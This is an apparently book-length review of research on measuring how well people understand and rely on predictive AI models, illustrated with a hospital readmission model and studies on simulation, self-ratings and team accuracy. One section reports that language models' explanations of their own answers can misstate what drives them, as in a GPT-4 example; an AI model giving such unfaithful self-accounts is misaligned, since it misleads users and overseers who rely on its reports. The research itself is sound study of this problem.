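Baer and colleagues removed that difficulty by changing only the accuracy of the explanation. They showed 200 people a series of wavy lines and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. The "AI" was a fixed rule that assigned a line to class A if the researchers had added a peak to it and to class B if they had added a valley. The added peak or valley covered 15% of the line's length. The rest of the line varied at random and had other peaks and valleys, so nobody could identify the added one by eye.

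A coloured band, like those that real explanation methods produce, highlighted part of the line. For one group, it covered all of the important stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of it. The band didn't reveal which class the line belonged to, so it could stay on screen during the test. Everyone had 20 training lines with feedback, then 20 test lines without.

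| Share of the stretch covered | Average accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance, or it could be as large as 15 points. Accuracy fell little further between 70% and 55%, because people at 70% were already close to guessing. Guessing on all 20 items would give scores with a standard deviation of 11 points, and the actual standard deviations were 13 and 12.5.

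The people with fully correct bands averaged 69%, but few of them scored close to that. Their scores fell into two clusters, one near chance and one much higher. Of the 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 right, which a guesser has a 0.6% chance of doing. The others had the same information but did not learn to use it. A hospital that reported only its nurses' average score could hide a similar split.

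Baer and colleagues asked those 23 accurate predictors what the AI was looking for. Twelve named the peaks and valleys, nine described a wrong pattern, and two described none. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule but struggled to explain it, since an abstract line is hard to describe. Others may have learned to associate certain shapes with certain answers without working out why.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that a person can reproduce what a transparent process does without understanding it. For example, a nurse might believe that the readmission model flags old people. Age has no effect on the score, but older patients have more admissions, so she predicts most of the flags correctly. She will mispredict a young patient with three admissions, and she may wrongly suspect the model of age bias. A test of typical patients would not expose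 her mistake, so the hospital has to include young patients with many admissions and old patients with none, and also ask her to name the features the model uses.

The experiment was artificial, which limits what a hospital can learn from it. Real explanations can be wrong in ways other than being shifted sideways. The experiment also had no group without a band, so it is unclear whether a band at 70% was useless or misleading. The results do suggest that an explanation can be mostly correct and still leave people guessing what the model will predict.

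### Rules against weights

Researchers have argued for years about whether people understand models better through rules or through weights. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested both on 340 people. They trained small neural networks to sort wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they are edible, using six facts about each wine or mushroom. One group saw a decision tree that approximated each network. A second saw a weight for each fact, and could multiply each fact's value by its weight and add up the results. A third sometimes saw the tree and sometimes the weights. The researchers named the categories "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants could not rely on what they knew about mushrooms.

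Each person made 40 forward predictions with feedback, some with the explanation on screen and some from memory. People given rules did much better when they could see them (79% against 64% for mushrooms, and 75% against 64% for wine). Hiding the explanation made no significant difference for people given weights. A weight, such as alcohol counting strongly towards Type 2, is easier to remember than a tree of thresholds.

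Neither kind of explanation was better overall. With the explanation on screen, rules did better than weights for mushrooms, by 79% to 66%. From memory, weights did better than rules for wine, by 72% to 64%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think this is partly because the facts about wine combine in a simpler way that a weighted sum can capture. A hospital could reasonably give nurses rules if they will appear beside every score, and weights if nurses have to remember the explanation.

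People found counterfactuals much harder. They had to change one fact, by as little as possible, so that the network would switch its answer. For wine, people given weights succeeded 44% of the time and those given rules 27%. Guessing would succeed less than half the time on this task, because most random edits would not switch the answer.

The scores also reflect faults in the explanations. The trees and weights matched the network on 90% of the test cases, so a person who applied them perfectly would get 90% in the forward test. The match was worse near the point where the answer switches. Someone could change a wine's values to just past the tree's threshold and find that the network still gave the old answer. A hospital that uses this test should score each edit against the explanation as well as the model. If an edit changes the explanation's answer but not the model's, the nurse has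 understood the explanation, but the explanation is wrong about the model.

These results look better than a hospital should expect, for two reasons. Another 300 people failed the initial comprehension questions and did not take part, so the results describe roughly the better half of those who tried. Everyone who took part also saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show how much people would have learned from the feedback alone.

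### Language models that explain themselves

A language model's explanation of its own answer can be wrong about the model, even when fluent English makes it easy to believe. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. Anyone who read this would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca too, but it said the opposite.

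Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations let people predict its other answers. After the model answered a question and explained its answer, software wrote related questions. People used the explanation to infer, where they could, how the model would answer each one. The researchers discarded the questions for which the explanation implied nothing, then calculated "precision", the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the answer people had inferred.

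On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, precision averaged 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 50% expected from guessing is too low a baseline. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly, so a well-informed person who ignored the explanations and gave the true answer might have scored nearly 80%. This comparison is rough because precision was measured on related questions, not the original ones. On a second task, judging which of two replies people had preferred, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 draw the inferences instead of people. Precision was 89%, although the models were right only 67% of the time. This suggests the explanations were more informative about the models on this task, though people might not have drawn the same inferences as GPT-4.

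Precision also doesn't measure how much an explanation covers. In the yes-or-no task, people could infer an answer to only 59% of the related questions. Explanations that people found more convincing were no more precise, with a correlation of about 0.02, so training a model to give explanations that people like may not help them predict it.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and newer ones may explain themselves better. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared several types of explanation, though on three small open models. Each model answered a question about a Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini, a larger model, then predicted the small model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

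| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| An explanation the model wrote after answering | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded fluently | 2 |
| The single most influential word or word fragment | −1 to 1 |

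Much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning, which looks like the best explanation by far, had little to do with the particular model. The judge gained 24 points when it used Llama's reasoning to predict Llama's answers, and 18 points when it used the same reasoning to predict the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that would help anyone answer the question. In one success that Hong and Roth describe, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention a certain office, and the second question is about that office.

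This is a new form of the problem in which the nurse predicts what will happen to patients instead of what the model will output. Testers could reduce it by using questions on which the models give different answers, since people can't predict those answers from general knowledge of the passage. The problem may also explain why Hong and Roth found a large advantage for step-by-step reasoning when Chen and colleagues found no clear one. Chen and colleagues counted only what an explanation implied, while Hong and Roth's judge could use anything in it.

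People also form expectations of a chatbot without reading any explanation. A clerk who sees one summarise a difficult discharge letter may assume that it can count the admissions in a patient's file, because a person who could write the summary could also do the count. A hospital could test these expectations by showing staff a few of the chatbot's answers and asking whether it will get other questions right. The hospital would score their replies in the same way as predictions of a model's errors.

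Hase and Bansal, Baer and colleagues, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues all asked people to predict what a model would output. But a nurse deciding whether to override a score can already see the output, and must predict whether it is wrong. That ability has had less attention than it deserves. The experiment with the wavy lines could not test it, because the AI was never wrong.

### Whether simulated users can replace people

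Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers would like software to take the tests instead. Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drew the same inferences from explanations as people did, using kappa to measure agreement.

| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-3.5 | A person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Preferred replies | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

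GPT-4 agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other. This is good evidence that a language model can stand in for a person reading one explanation and answering one question. On the second task, though, people agreed so little that matching them isn't much of an achievement.

Most users see many cases over weeks, forget most of them and pick up habits. Some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned from only 16 examples, whereas a language model can use all 16 at once. Hong and Roth leave open how closely their judge's predictions match those people would make.

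The choice of simulated user can also change the result. A second judge, DeepSeek-R1, ranked the main types of explanation in a similar order to GPT-5-mini. But Hong and Roth also trained a small "student" model on the explanations to see whether it would learn to imitate the original model. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently helped the student, even though the influential sentences had helped the judge a great deal. The judge may better represent nurses who consult explanations while they work, and the student those who have to learn from explanations in a training course.

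Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a simulated user that, like people, forgets facts it hasn't used recently, makes noisy judgements and gives up accuracy to save time. It chooses among strategies that the researchers had seen among 24 students thinking aloud, such as tracing a path through the tree or repeating an earlier edit. Across 12 combinations of dataset and explanation, its accuracy in the forward test was typically within 2 percentage points of people's. In the counterfactual test, the typical gap was 5.5 points.

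These figures overstate how well the simulation works, because the researchers tuned it to each participant's answers and then compared it with the same participants. This is like scoring a predictive model on its training data. A stronger test would be to predict how new people will do with a new kind of explanation before anybody has tried it. *CoAX* (2026) describes another simulated user, for forward simulation, that was also based on the reasoning of real participants, so both projects needed to study people before they could simulate them.

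Simulated users seem most useful for discarding bad explanations early. If a capable language model can't predict the readmission model any better with a list of facts than without it, the hospital has little reason to spend its nurses' time on that list. An improvement is weaker evidence that the list would help nurses, because the language model may be using information that a nurse would overlook or forget.

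The hospital has to test its own nurses to find out whether they understand the model. It cannot learn this from a simulation, because even with perfect explanations, more than half of Baer and colleagues' participants scored below 16 out of 20. The test need not take long, as those participants typically finished 40 predictions and a questionnaire in about 12 minutes.

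## Surveys and self-ratings: the control people want and the understanding they claim

If a hospital asks its nurses how much control they want over a model, it can mostly trust their answers, because they know their own preferences best. But they may misjudge how well they understand the model.

### How much automation data scientists want

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed employees of a multinational IT company in May 2020 for *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?*. They posted the survey in data science chat channels with roughly 2,000 readers and analysed answers from 217 people who had worked on data science projects. Respondents said how much automation they would like at each project stage they had taken part in.

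| Preferred level of automation | Average share across ten stages |
|---|---|
| None, or only what a person directs | 22% |
| Software suggests and a person directs | 42% |
| Software directs, with a person involved | 22% |
| Full automation | 14% |

The first row is what remains after subtracting the three shares that Wang and colleagues report from 100%. They label the two middle levels inconsistently, so it is safer to use the combined figure of 64% for respondents who wanted to share the work with software. Most respondents said they currently worked without automation, so they wanted more automation than they had.

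Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, interviewed 16 people who had used automated machine learning professionally. Each interview lasted about an hour, and all took place between October 2019 and March 2020. The work these people had automated can be compared with what the survey respondents wanted.

| Stage | What survey respondents wanted | What interviewees did |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to predict | Little automation | All 4 who did this worked by hand |
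| Creating features | More automation than in most stages | 6 of 9 did at least some by hand |
| Building and tuning the model | More automation than in most stages | All 11 who tuned a model automated it |
| Checking the model | Less automation | 7 of 9 worked by hand |
| Putting the model into use | The most demand for full automation | 6 of 11 automated it |

The interviewees also spent about half their time preparing data, and did about 80% of those tasks by hand.

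Preferences in the survey depended on people's jobs. Data scientists mostly wanted to stay involved, while domain experts generally wanted more automation and preferred to fully automate model building. But domain experts agreed with everyone else that people should decide what the model is for. People seem to want control over the work they know, which fits Dawes's view that experts are better at choosing which facts to use than at combining them.

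The survey is weaker evidence about domain experts than about data scientists, because most respondents had technical jobs and some stages had no answers from people in certain roles. Only 75 of the 217 people finished the survey, and all of them worked for the same company.

Wang and colleagues conclude that automated systems should always keep a person in the loop. Their survey can't support this, because it measured what people wanted, not whether human involvement made models better. Respondents may also have been thinking of their jobs, which Wang and colleagues note full automation could threaten.

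The explanations people ask for may not help them. Respondents rated information about the software's confidence as the most important kind of explanation, but showing people an AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Those experiments were not about building models, however.

### Why people keep control

The people Xin and colleagues interviewed stayed involved for practical reasons. An automatic search can take far too long unless someone limits it, and one researcher got better results by restricting the software to a single kind of model. Several people built a second model by hand to check the automatic one.

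Others kept control to understand the result. Six interviewees had gone back to building models by hand for important projects, which at least requires thinking about each step. A product manager who used an automatic tool to detect fraud said it was basically impossible to explain to colleagues how the model had decided on a transaction without going back to the documentation.

The same interviews contain evidence against keeping control. The researcher who had restricted the software said that on other occasions it found models she would never have tried, and that these beat her usual choices. A novice took longer with the software than without it because it suggested so many unfamiliar models to explore. A programme manager complained that the tools weren't customisable enough, then realised during the interview that he didn't need more options.

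His change of mind suggests that survey answers about control may be less firm than they look. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people wanted some control over a forecast but cared little about how much. If that is also true of building models, a survey that makes people choose among five levels will record a precise preference that many of them don't have.

Xin and colleagues argue that automation cannot replace people in this work. Sixteen interviews can show why people believe this, but not whether they are right. Both studies also predate AI agents that can clean data and invent features, tasks that several interviewees thought software would never do well. People who have watched an agent do this work might hand over more of it or want to check more. Wang and colleagues expected answers to change as more people used automation. They cite an earlier study in which 30 data scientists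 said they would trust automatically built models less than those built by colleagues, but none had used a tool that builds models automatically. A hospital should therefore ask its staff again after they have worked with a new system for a while.

### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand everyday objects better than they do. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied this tendency, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth, using objects such as bicycles and zips. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people felt they knew how these objects worked until they had to explain them in detail, and then their confidence collapsed. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, lists this illusion among the ways in which people fail to understand or are misled.

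A predictive model could produce the same illusion. For example, a nurse might read next to a patient's risk score that heart failure and a recent admission raised it. She follows the explanation and agrees with it, so she feels that she understands the model. But she may have no idea how the model would score a patient with three recent admissions and a healthy heart.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) separates users' satisfaction with an explanation from how well they understand the system. Its Explanation Satisfaction Scale measures satisfaction. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a version with eight statements, which people rate on a five-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". They rate, for example, whether the explanation is satisfying, whether it "seems complete", and whether they know from it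 how the system works.

Only the nurse can say whether an explanation satisfies her. She can't easily judge whether it is complete, because she can't see what it leaves out. If the hospital's records omit stays at other hospitals and the explanation doesn't mention this, she may still give it the top rating for completeness. The hospital could test whether she knows how the system works. An average of all eight ratings mixes satisfaction, completeness and understanding, so a high score shows that people like the explanation but is weak evidence of what they have learned from it.

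Low ratings of understanding can be more useful than high ones. If half the nurses say they can't tell what the number beside a patient's name means, the hospital can rewrite the display without first testing their understanding. Ratings also suit questions about feelings, such as whether nurses feel free to override a score, though the hospital would have to check its records to see whether they ever do.

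An explanation can also improve people's opinion of a system that is failing. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), people judged systems that answer questions about pictures, including some that were given only greyscale pictures. Even though the systems' answers were wrong, people's median rating of their competence was 2 with explanations and 1 without. People rated every ability higher when they saw explanations, although the researchers had expected the explanations to reveal that the systems couldn't see colour.

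### Ratings before and after a test

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of understanding among people with no technical training. They studied systems that explain one prediction at a time and leave users to work out how the model behaves in general. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025), participants rated their own understanding lower after a test of their mental model, their internal picture of how the system behaves. Rong and colleagues call this drop consistent. *Irresponsible Counselors* reports that participants also did badly at predicting the system's decisions in new cases.

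A lower rating isn't necessarily more accurate, since a difficult test can shake the confidence of someone who did well. Researchers have to compare each person's two ratings with their score to tell which is more accurate. Still, a hospital that wants to use self-ratings could easily make them more realistic by having nurses first predict the model's output for a few patients.

Ratings given before and after an explanation can stay the same even when people think they understand more, because the standard they judge themselves against can change. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants gave their understanding of an AI system the same rating after seeing explanations as before, but said in their own words that it had improved. At first they judged themselves against a short introduction, and later against all the information they now knew existed and hadn't had time to read.

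A hospital could make the same mistake with a training course. If nurses rate their understanding at 4 out of 7 both before and after, the course may look useless even if they learned a lot. The hospital could ask them afterwards to re-rate their earlier understanding by their new standard. But some would probably exaggerate their progress to justify the time they spent, so a test would be better.

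### A quiz beside a self-rating

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave 199 people recruited online both a quiz and a self-rating. The participants studied a model that sorted applicants to a graduate programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", by adding up weighted facts about each applicant, such as test scores.

Some participants browsed fixed profiles of applicants with the model's decisions. Others could change an applicant's details and see whether the decision changed. Some people in each of these groups also saw a chart of how the facts added up. A control group saw only a list of the facts the model used.

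Every participant answered 12 questions about what the model would do and rated their agreement with "I understand the admission algorithm" from 1 to 7. In three of the questions, Cheng and colleagues hid the name of a fact and asked what would happen if its value rose, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense, such as the belief that better marks must help.

| What people saw | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-rating out of 7 | Minutes spent |
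|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles and chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable profiles | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable profiles and chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

These explanations rank in nearly the same order by self-rating as by quiz score. An organisation that chose by self-ratings alone would have picked the best one, though the differences between some rows could be due to chance.

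The exception is the chart. Averaged over the fixed and adjustable profiles, it added about 0.7 correct answers but almost nothing to the self-ratings. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart showed people how complicated the model was, so they didn't realise how much they had learned. That is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. Letting people adjust the profiles added 1.6 correct answers and 0.4 points to the self-ratings. At the same rate, the chart would have added only about 0.15 points, and with roughly 40 people in each group, chance could easily hide an effect of that size. (Cheng and colleagues report larger gains in the quiz, apparently because they counted the control group among the people who saw fixed profiles without a chart.)

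Self-ratings were worse at showing which individuals understood the model. People who reported more technical literacy rated their understanding higher but did no better on the quiz. People with a university degree got about one more answer right but did not rate their understanding higher. A hospital that chose its expert users by asking who felt they understood the model might select the nurses most comfortable with computers.

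People with adjustable profiles also spent much longer on the task, so some of their advantage may have come from extra study. Other experiments with interactive explanations have had mixed results, according to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of such research.

### Getting people to describe the model

Researchers can also ask people what they think the model does and compare their answers with what it actually does. One method is to have people think aloud as they work. For example, a nurse predicting which of two patients a readmission model will flag might say it must be the older man, which shows that she thinks the model uses age. Thinking aloud may also change how she thinks, because she has to find a reason for each choice.

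The researcher could also have the nurse draw the model, with an arrow to the score from each fact she thinks affects it. A missing or unnecessary arrow is easy to spot, but a drawing shows less clearly how the facts combine. The researcher could instead ask her to explain the model as if to a new colleague. This is closest to what Rozenblit and Keil did and gives her the best chance of discovering what she doesn't know, though it favours people who are good at explaining.

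Researchers code the answers, which means sorting them into categories that can be counted. For the readmission model, they might have one code for each fact the nurse names correctly, one for each fact she wrongly includes, and one for knowing that a score of five triggers a call. A nurse who explains that the model "flags old people who keep coming in" gets credit for recent admissions and a mark for a false belief about age. She gets no credit for heart failure or living alone.

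Two people should code the same answers separately, because another reader might take "keep coming in" to mean visits to a clinic. Cohen's kappa can measure their agreement, as it does for a nurse and a model. Suppose each coder finds a false belief about age in 10 of 100 answers, but only five of those answers are the same. The coders agree on 90 of the 100 answers, but kappa is only 0.44, which suggests they need a clearer definition of the belief.

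In the study by Xin and colleagues, three of the researchers coded the interviews independently and settled differences in weekly meetings. The team chose not to calculate agreement between coders because they worried that a statistic would marginalise some perspectives. That is reasonable when a study collects reasons for wanting control, but a study that reports how many people understood a model needs a measure of agreement, because its main result depends on how the coders judged each answer.

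### Data scientists who misread their tools

Professional training doesn't prevent the illusion. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists who used one of two tools for understanding models that predict people's incomes. InterpretML fits a model that adds up a separate effect for each fact about a person, so it can draw every effect as a curve. SHAP splits a more complex model's prediction into a contribution from each fact.

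The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Eleven data scientists then explored the data and the model with one of the tools and answered questions. On average, they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Only four noticed the problem with age. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

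These participants rated their confidence that they understood the tools' charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. They gave them a tutorial and showed them three kinds of chart. One axis of each chart measured how much a fact contributed to the model's predictions, and participants had to describe in their own words what that axis represented.

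| Chart | Accurate | Partly accurate | Repeated the axis title | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| Effect of one fact | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| Importance of every fact | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

The numbers in the first column are tiny partly because the standard was strict. Someone who wrote only "score" may have understood more than they wrote. But around half of the descriptions were wrong, and many of these participants thought the axis showed the model's predictions or the true answers in the data.

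Three of the researchers coded these descriptions and discussed them until they agreed on every one, so the final codes don't show how often they disagreed at first. To code whether people voiced any suspicion about the data, the model or the tools, two coders both rated a sample of 12% of the responses and agreed on all of them. The sample covered only about 24 people, so the coders could still have disagreed on as many as one in eight responses if both had coded the full set. The sample may also have contained hardly any difficult cases, since few participants voiced any suspicion.

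For some participants, the researchers had rearranged the labels so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they considered it about as ready for use as the others did. Roughly two thirds of all participants rated it as ready. Many relied on their experience or on the mere existence of the charts. People who had more experience with machine learning, and those who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model.

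The survey also contains the best evidence in favour of self-ratings. People's confidence that they understood the charts correlated at 0.49 with their accuracy on four multiple-choice questions about them, though it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Part of the correlation may reflect the difference between the tools, because people who used InterpretML were both more accurate and more confident than those who used SHAP.

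### What open answers can catch

A typical multiple-choice question was which fact was the third most important. Anyone can answer that by finding the third-longest bar, even if they think the bars show people's incomes. By asking people to describe the axis, Kaur and colleagues found a misunderstanding that a correct choice would have hidden. This is the main argument for open answers, since whoever writes a multiple-choice test has to guess in advance what people might get wrong.

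Open answers can also expose a fault in the study itself that a trust rating could not reveal. Cheng and colleagues found that none of their explanations changed how much people trusted the admissions model. When participants wrote down their reasons, some said they couldn't trust a model with "mystery variables", meaning the facts whose names the researchers had hidden to make the quiz fairer.

However, a poor description doesn't prove that someone can't use what they know. Of the 23 people who predicted most accurately in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 11 named the wrong pattern or none. Open answers also take a long time to code, so a hospital with hundreds of nurses couldn't easily use them with everyone.

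The hospital could start by asking a dozen nurses to explain the readmission model, then use their mistakes to write a multiple-choice quiz for the rest. If several of them think a score of five means a 5% chance of readmission, that should be one of the wrong answers. The quiz would be quick to mark and would test for mistakes that nurses make.

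## Experiments on whether understanding improves decisions

A hospital tests how well its nurses understand a model that predicts readmissions, hoping that nurses who understand it will override it at the right times. If nurses who score well don't do this, a high score is a poor reason to give a nurse more control over the model's predictions.

### What good use of a model looks like

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose the readmission model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a nurse follows it for 80 of the 100.

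| | Model right (80 patients) | Model wrong (20 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse follows | 75 | 5 (over-reliance) |
| Nurse overrides | 5 (under-reliance) | 15 |

Her final decisions are right for 75 + 15 = 90 patients, ten more than the model alone. Another nurse also follows the model for 80 patients but picks the 20 overrides at random. On average, 64 of the predictions she follows are right and four of her overrides correct an error, so she is right about 68 patients.

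Both nurses agree with the model 80% of the time, but one follows 94% of its right predictions and overrides 75% of its wrong ones, while the other follows 80% and overrides 20%. To tell the nurses apart, the hospital has to calculate both of these rates for each nurse.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predictions. The researchers varied how they presented the model. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and people either saw its formula or did not. The two-feature formula was:

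price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After 10 practice apartments, people with a model went through 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict (forward simulation), saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

The last two apartments had unusual layouts. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued this small apartment at about $1.5 million.

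As the researchers expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But this did not help them use the model on the ten ordinary apartments. They followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, even though people would have been more accurate on average if they had simply copied the model. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated prediction than people who didn't, so they were worse at correcting a large error.

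The results for the two-bathroom apartment were less clear. It had sold for $649,000, and the two models predicted about $1.2 million and $1.1 million. People who saw a formula moved about as far from these predictions as people who had a model but saw no formula, but their price estimates were less accurate. Every group with a model did worse on this apartment than the group without one. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, had similar results, so New York's unusual prices don't explain them.

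These comparisons between displays show that a display can help people predict a model's output without improving their decisions. They don't show whether, among people who saw the same display, those who predicted the model best also made the best estimates.

### Testing the information-overload account

In the third experiment, participants who could see the model's formula corrected its errors as well as the other participants did. All 1,000 participants had estimated all 12 prices before they heard about a model. They then saw each of their estimates beside the model's prediction and could revise their estimate.

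This design let the researchers measure the "weight of advice", which is how far people move from their first estimate towards a prediction, divided by the distance between that estimate and the prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model as for the hidden eight-feature one. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

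Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why showing the formula had done harm in the earlier experiments but not in this one. One was information overload, since people busy with the formula may have overlooked the strange number of bathrooms. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the earlier experiments, people wrote down their guess of the model's prediction before estimating the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed well, so for the odd apartments, the number they wrote down first was probably far too high.

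The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the model's inflated predictions, so anchoring on their own guesses can't fully explain this effect. With the warning, the difference between people who saw the formula and those who didn't disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, if the difference was measured about as precisely with the warning as without it, chance could explain the change.

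The warning shows that people had missed something they could use once they noticed it. It is less certain that they missed it because they had too much information. The two-feature formula contains only three numbers, and the eight-feature one was not clearly worse for spotting errors. People may have checked the arithmetic instead of thinking about the apartment, which could happen with a formula of any length. Overload better explains the results for ordinary apartments, where people who could see the eight-feature formula made the least accurate estimates.

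The researchers suggest that software could warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate first, or hide the formula until users ask for it. For example, a readmission model could warn a nurse that a patient has a rare combination of diagnoses, but not about stays at other hospitals that are missing from its records.

A visible formula still helps people who have time to look for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the odd apartments by noticing how much the formula added for a bathroom. A hospital's statistician could do the same with the readmission model and tell the nurses what to watch for.

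### Learning where a model goes wrong

People who could calculate the three-bathroom apartment's predicted price still had to realise that the price was absurd. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this second kind of knowledge separately in *Beyond Accuracy*. They built a game in which players had to learn what they call a model's "error boundary", the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

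Players inspected objects on a production line with advice from an AI called Marvin. If they accepted Marvin's verdict on whether an object was defective, they earned 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could instead press a button that computed the correct answer but earned them nothing. They had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Because one wrong verdict cancelled the earnings from four right ones, accepting made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. A player who was 70% sure of Marvin should have pressed the button. Likewise, if missing a readmission is much worse than making an unnecessary call, a nurse may have good reason to call a patient even when the model is probably right that the patient is low-risk.

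Players gradually learned the error boundary. In one player's game, Marvin was wrong about all small circles. She first learned to distrust small red circles, but kept losing money on small blue ones until she learned to distrust those separately. She worked out that colour was irrelevant only after another mistake. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45.

Players earned more when Marvin's errors followed one simple pattern, such as all red squares, than when the errors followed two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. A hospital might therefore get better decisions from a slightly less accurate model if nurses can learn where it fails.

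The game makes this learning look easier than it would be on a ward. Players found out immediately whether each decision was right, whereas a nurse has to wait weeks to learn whether a patient returned. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably excluded some who had tried and failed. Because the game rewarded only knowledge of Marvin's errors, the experiment was very unlikely to show that this knowledge was useless.

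*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) gives better evidence that this knowledge is useful, because it used a battle game that players could also win by skill. Researchers had sabotaged an AI that players could use, so that it stopped attacking in certain situations, for instance when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the fault made better choices about when to use the AI. They could also work around the fault by luring enemies out of that corner. Better players may have understood the fault sooner, which would exaggerate the apparent benefit of understanding it. But the result agrees with earlier research cited in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), in which teams tended to perform better when people perceived the AI more accurately.

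A nurse who knows that the readmission model ignores stays at other hospitals can also work around this fault by asking patients about them. She could learn about the fault from a behaviour description, the term *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) uses for details of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. The content would come from the hospital's local audit.

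*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) examines how such knowledge can become harmful when the model changes. Suppose an update makes the readmission model correct for 85 of 100 patients instead of 80, but the nurse from the first example keeps overriding it for the same kinds of patient, who make up 20 of the 100. If the new model is correct for 18 of those 20, her overrides create 18 errors and correct two. Her decisions are now correct for 85 − 18 + 2 = 69 patients, down from 90, even though the model has improved. The hospital should tell nurses which errors an update has fixed and test them again.

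### Explanations and team accuracy

Software can also explain each prediction, in the hope that a bad explanation will alert the user to a bad prediction. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier studies and found that people decided more accurately with explanations, but that the AI alone would have done better still. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other.

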